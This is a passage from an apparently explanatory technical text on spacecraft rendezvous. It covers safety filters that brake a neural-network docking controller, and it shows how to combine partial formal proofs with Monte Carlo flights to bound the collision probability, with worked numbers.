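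Suppose a chaser like the one in the docking problem heads straight for a station at 0.5 m/s, and its thrusters can brake at 1/12 m/s². Ignoring the orbital terms, the chaser needs v²/2a = 1.5 metres to stop. The filter predicts the motion for the next second and checks that the chaser stays clear of the station and could still stop short of it afterwards.

If the network commands zero thrust, the chaser covers 0.5 metres and then needs 1.5 metres to stop, a total of 2 metres. If the network commands full thrust toward the station, the chaser covers 0.54 metres, reaches 0.583 m/s and needs another 2.04 metres to stop, a total of 2.58 metres. At a distance of 2.3 metres, the filter would therefore let the chaser coast but would block the full thrust and brake instead.

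Under the braking rule, if the chaser can stop in time now, it can still stop in time one second later, whatever the network commands. The proof involves only the rule, so it holds for a network of any size and after retraining. When the requirement is only to avoid collisions, using such a rule is often the easiest way to handle an *unknown* verdict.

The filter doesn't guarantee that the chaser will dock, because a bad network could keep triggering the brakes. It also needs a good position estimate and working thrusters, so it can't replace passive safety. Finally, it needs a safe backup command. A chaser can stop, but a lander low on fuel may have no safe command left.

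Jain and colleagues cite several studies that put such filters around learned docking and inspection controllers. When shapes and motion are more complicated, no simple formula describes the set of states that can still avoid a collision, so some designers use machine learning to estimate that set as well. Thorup and colleagues trained a second value function for this purpose. When its value falls below a margin, the filter fires the thrusters at full power in the direction that raises the value fastest.

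Their tests show that a learned filter cannot guarantee that a controller will avoid collisions. They added the filter to all the controllers they compared, including a plain model predictive controller, which still collided in 15.8% of 500 flights in the six-variable problem. Their own controller had no collisions from the same 500 starts, so all of those collisions were avoidable.

### Combining a proof with random flights

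If some pieces remain undecided, Monte Carlo testing can concentrate on them. Let u be the probability that a flight starts in an undecided piece, and q the probability that such a flight fails. If every other flight is proved safe, the overall failure probability is u × q.

Take the rendezvous map from earlier, with 92.2% of the region accepted, and suppose that those bounds are sound and that every start is equally likely. Then u is 7.8%. If 3,000 random flights from the undecided pieces all succeed, q is at most about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, by the 3/N rule. The overall failure probability is therefore at most

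0.078 × 0.001 = 0.000078,

or about 8 in 100,000. Getting the same bound by sampling the whole region would take about 38,000 clean runs. The saving is the same factor of 13 for stricter targets: a bound of one in a million takes about 234,000 clean runs instead of 3 million.

One failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 12 in 100,000, if the test plan allowed for it. Flights from the earlier search for failures don't count toward the 3,000.

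The argument fails if the bounds are not sound. Evans and Armellin estimate their remainders, so their 92.2% is not proved in the sense needed here. If flights failed from 0.1% of the accepted area, about 9 flights in 10,000 would fail, which is 12 times the calculated bound, and runs in the undecided pieces would never reveal it. Sampling the whole region with 38,000 runs would produce about 35 failures. Another 3,000 runs from random starts in the accepted pieces would be a sensible precaution, with a 95% chance of exposing a flaw of that size. The same problem arises if the real spacecraft has navigation errors or held commands that the proof leaves out.

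The bound on the failure rate also may not hold if the assumed distribution of starting states is wrong. The accepted pieces stay safe however the starts are distributed, but u, the share of flights that start in the undecided pieces, changes. If position errors follow the bell curves described earlier, u is at most 1.1%, and the bound falls to about 1 in 100,000. If a navigation bias causes nearly every chaser to start in the undecided pieces, the bound rises to about 1 in 1,000. Both figures assume that the test flights were spread over those pieces in the same way as the real ones. Under that assumption, an engineer who knows only that at most 20% of flights will start there can still claim a failure rate of at most 2 in 10,000.
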